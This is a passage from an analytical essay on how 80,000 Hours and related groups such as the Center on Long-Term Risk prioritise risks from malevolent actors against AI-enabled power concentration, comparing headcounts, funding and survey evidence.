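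Forethought's work and 80,000 Hours' ranking are not independent evidence. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile of extreme power concentration, is a researcher at Forethought and co-wrote *AI-enabled coups* with Davidson and Finnveden. The earlier version of the profile was largely based on that paper. 80,000 Hours also names Forethought among the organisations whose advice it relies on, and Todd notes that MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours. The high rank of power concentration therefore partly reflects the opinion of the people who study it, though they may well be right.

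The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on s-risks, which is why it studies malicious personas and spite. Much of its other work is about conflict between powerful AI systems, which could cause suffering without any malice. The centre is drafting proposals for AI companies based on safe Pareto improvements, which are bargaining methods meant to leave no party worse off than it would otherwise have been. For example, two AI systems might agree in advance that if their bargaining fails, each will carry out a harmless substitute for whatever it threatened to do to the other.

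The centre's executive director stepped down in January 2025, and one of his two successors left in August. After these and other departures, the centre gave less priority to community building. For 2026 it planned to hire one to three empirical researchers, another researcher to study when interventions against s-risks are safe to try, and a community coordinator. It wanted to raise $400,000 to help pay for this growth and to keep a year's spending in reserve. This was the amount it still needed to reach its target budget, and only part of it would go to work on malicious AI.

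The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Baumann and the philosopher Magnus Vinding founded, prioritises preventing suffering, including that of animals and possible digital minds. It therefore treats intended harm as one source of severe suffering among several. Its founders have mostly reached people through books and essays. The EA Forum's topic page on malevolent actors lists Baumann's 2022 book on s-risks and one by Vinding on politics.

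That page also lists 37 posts from April 2020 to January 2026. Only about a dozen, including an audio version of the original essay, are mainly about malevolent people. Many of the others are about bioweapons, AI security or s-risks in general. The list is only a rough guide to how much has been written, because readers can apply such labels loosely and the list leaves out academic psychology, where research on dark traits is plentiful. Still, it suggests that the original essay did not start a large research programme within effective altruism.

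### People and money

The available figures measure different things, so they give only a rough sense of proportion:

| Work | People | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled power concentration | A few dozen, fewer of them full-time | One public grant programme of $4 million by September 2025, plus private funding | 80,000 Hours |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Three to five new posts planned for 2026 | $400,000 sought for 2026 | Center on Long-Term Risk |
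| AI alignment and control research | About 1,000 | Not given | Todd |
| All work on AI risks | Under 10,000 | Not given | 80,000 Hours |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | Not given | $1–2 billion a year | 80,000 Hours |
| Preventing pandemics of any kind | Not given | $1 billion from philanthropists | Todd |
| Ending factory farming | Not given | About $400 million a year from philanthropists | Todd |

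Todd also guesses that total spending aimed at preventing the worst pandemics is under $10 billion. This is compatible with the lower figure from 80,000 Hours, but the gap shows how much such estimates depend on which budgets an analyst counts. The $4 million for the programme is a total rather than an annual budget, yet work on engineered pandemics receives at least 250 times that amount each year. There is no comparable figure for malevolence itself, though 80,000 Hours says it knows of very little work on the topic.

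A problem can rank much higher because few people work on it. If 36 people work on power concentration and 1,000 on alignment and control, one more person increases the first group by 2.8 per cent and the second by 0.1 per cent. If a given percentage increase solved the same share of each problem, the extra person would do as much good in the first group as in the second even if power concentration were only 3.6 per cent as large a problem. 80,000 Hours can therefore place two problems next to each other near the top of its list without judging them equally dangerous.

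Extra people may not be very productive in a new field, though. The first few may spend years working out what to do, and with no agreed methods they can easily choose a useless project. The headcounts also leave out indirect effort, such as the work of courts. Even so, neglect should raise malevolence's rank, so some other consideration must be lowering it.

### What surveys can add

A survey that asked people to compare permanent tyranny with extinction would provide evidence from outside this small circle. Existing surveys of AI experts do not clearly separate the two. Todd cites a 2023 survey of thousands of researchers who had published at leading venues, in which the median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from AI, such as human extinction, at over 5 per cent. A respondent who feared permanent tyranny could give the same answer as one who feared extinction. The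 six-country survey described earlier asked people whom they would punish, not which risks they would pay to reduce. The six advisers behind the 2020 list proposed problems without scoring them against each other.

### Why malevolence has a modest rank

80,000 Hours attributes its lower ranking of risks from malevolent actors to a lack of good opportunities. If "opportunities" means jobs, this can't fully explain the ranking. 80,000 Hours gives its highest rating to preventing extreme power concentration, even though it says there "certainly aren't many jobs" in that area and advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly. Shallow research doesn't rule out a top rank either, since that profile is also marked "exploratory".

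Doubts about tractability better explain malevolence's lower ranking if they are about particular projects. 80,000 Hours admits that nobody yet knows what works against power concentration, but it can point to steps that AI companies and governments could take now, such as audits. The main proposal specific to malevolence is a test that does not exist yet and that powerful people would have to agree to take. This is a reasonable ground for ranking malevolence lower, though 80,000 Hours says it is relatively open to problems where what to do is very uncertain.

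There is less evidence that political sensitivity explains the rating. 80,000 Hours worries that publicity about power concentration could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble to seize power first. It also recommends less adversarial language and considers "power grabs" more provocative than "power concentration", which may be why it renamed the profile. These worries affected its advice on who should do the work, but it still put the problem at the top of its list. Malevolence is probably even more sensitive, because it invites people to diagnose living politicians. That might discourage donors and researchers without their saying so publicly, but 80,000 Hours does not mention it as a reason for the rating.

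Overlap with other causes is the best-supported explanation. When 80,000 Hours replaced its profile on stable totalitarianism, it said the new one covered similar ground. The further material it recommends on malevolent actors is mostly interviews about AI-enabled coups, cults that want to kill everyone, the theft of AI models and safeguards against bioweapons, all of which fall under other problems on its list. A reader who came to the profile worried about cruel rulers would probably end up working on one of those problems instead.

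A low estimate of the risk may also have contributed to malevolence's modest rank. Clare put the chance of stable totalitarianism at only about 0.3 per cent in a century, and the chance of malevolent control would be a fraction of that if many totalitarian rulers are not malevolent. But 80,000 Hours has not published a separate probability for malevolent control, and it gave power concentration its top rating despite high uncertainty about its scope. The modest rank therefore does not show that experts have measured the risk from malevolence and found it small.
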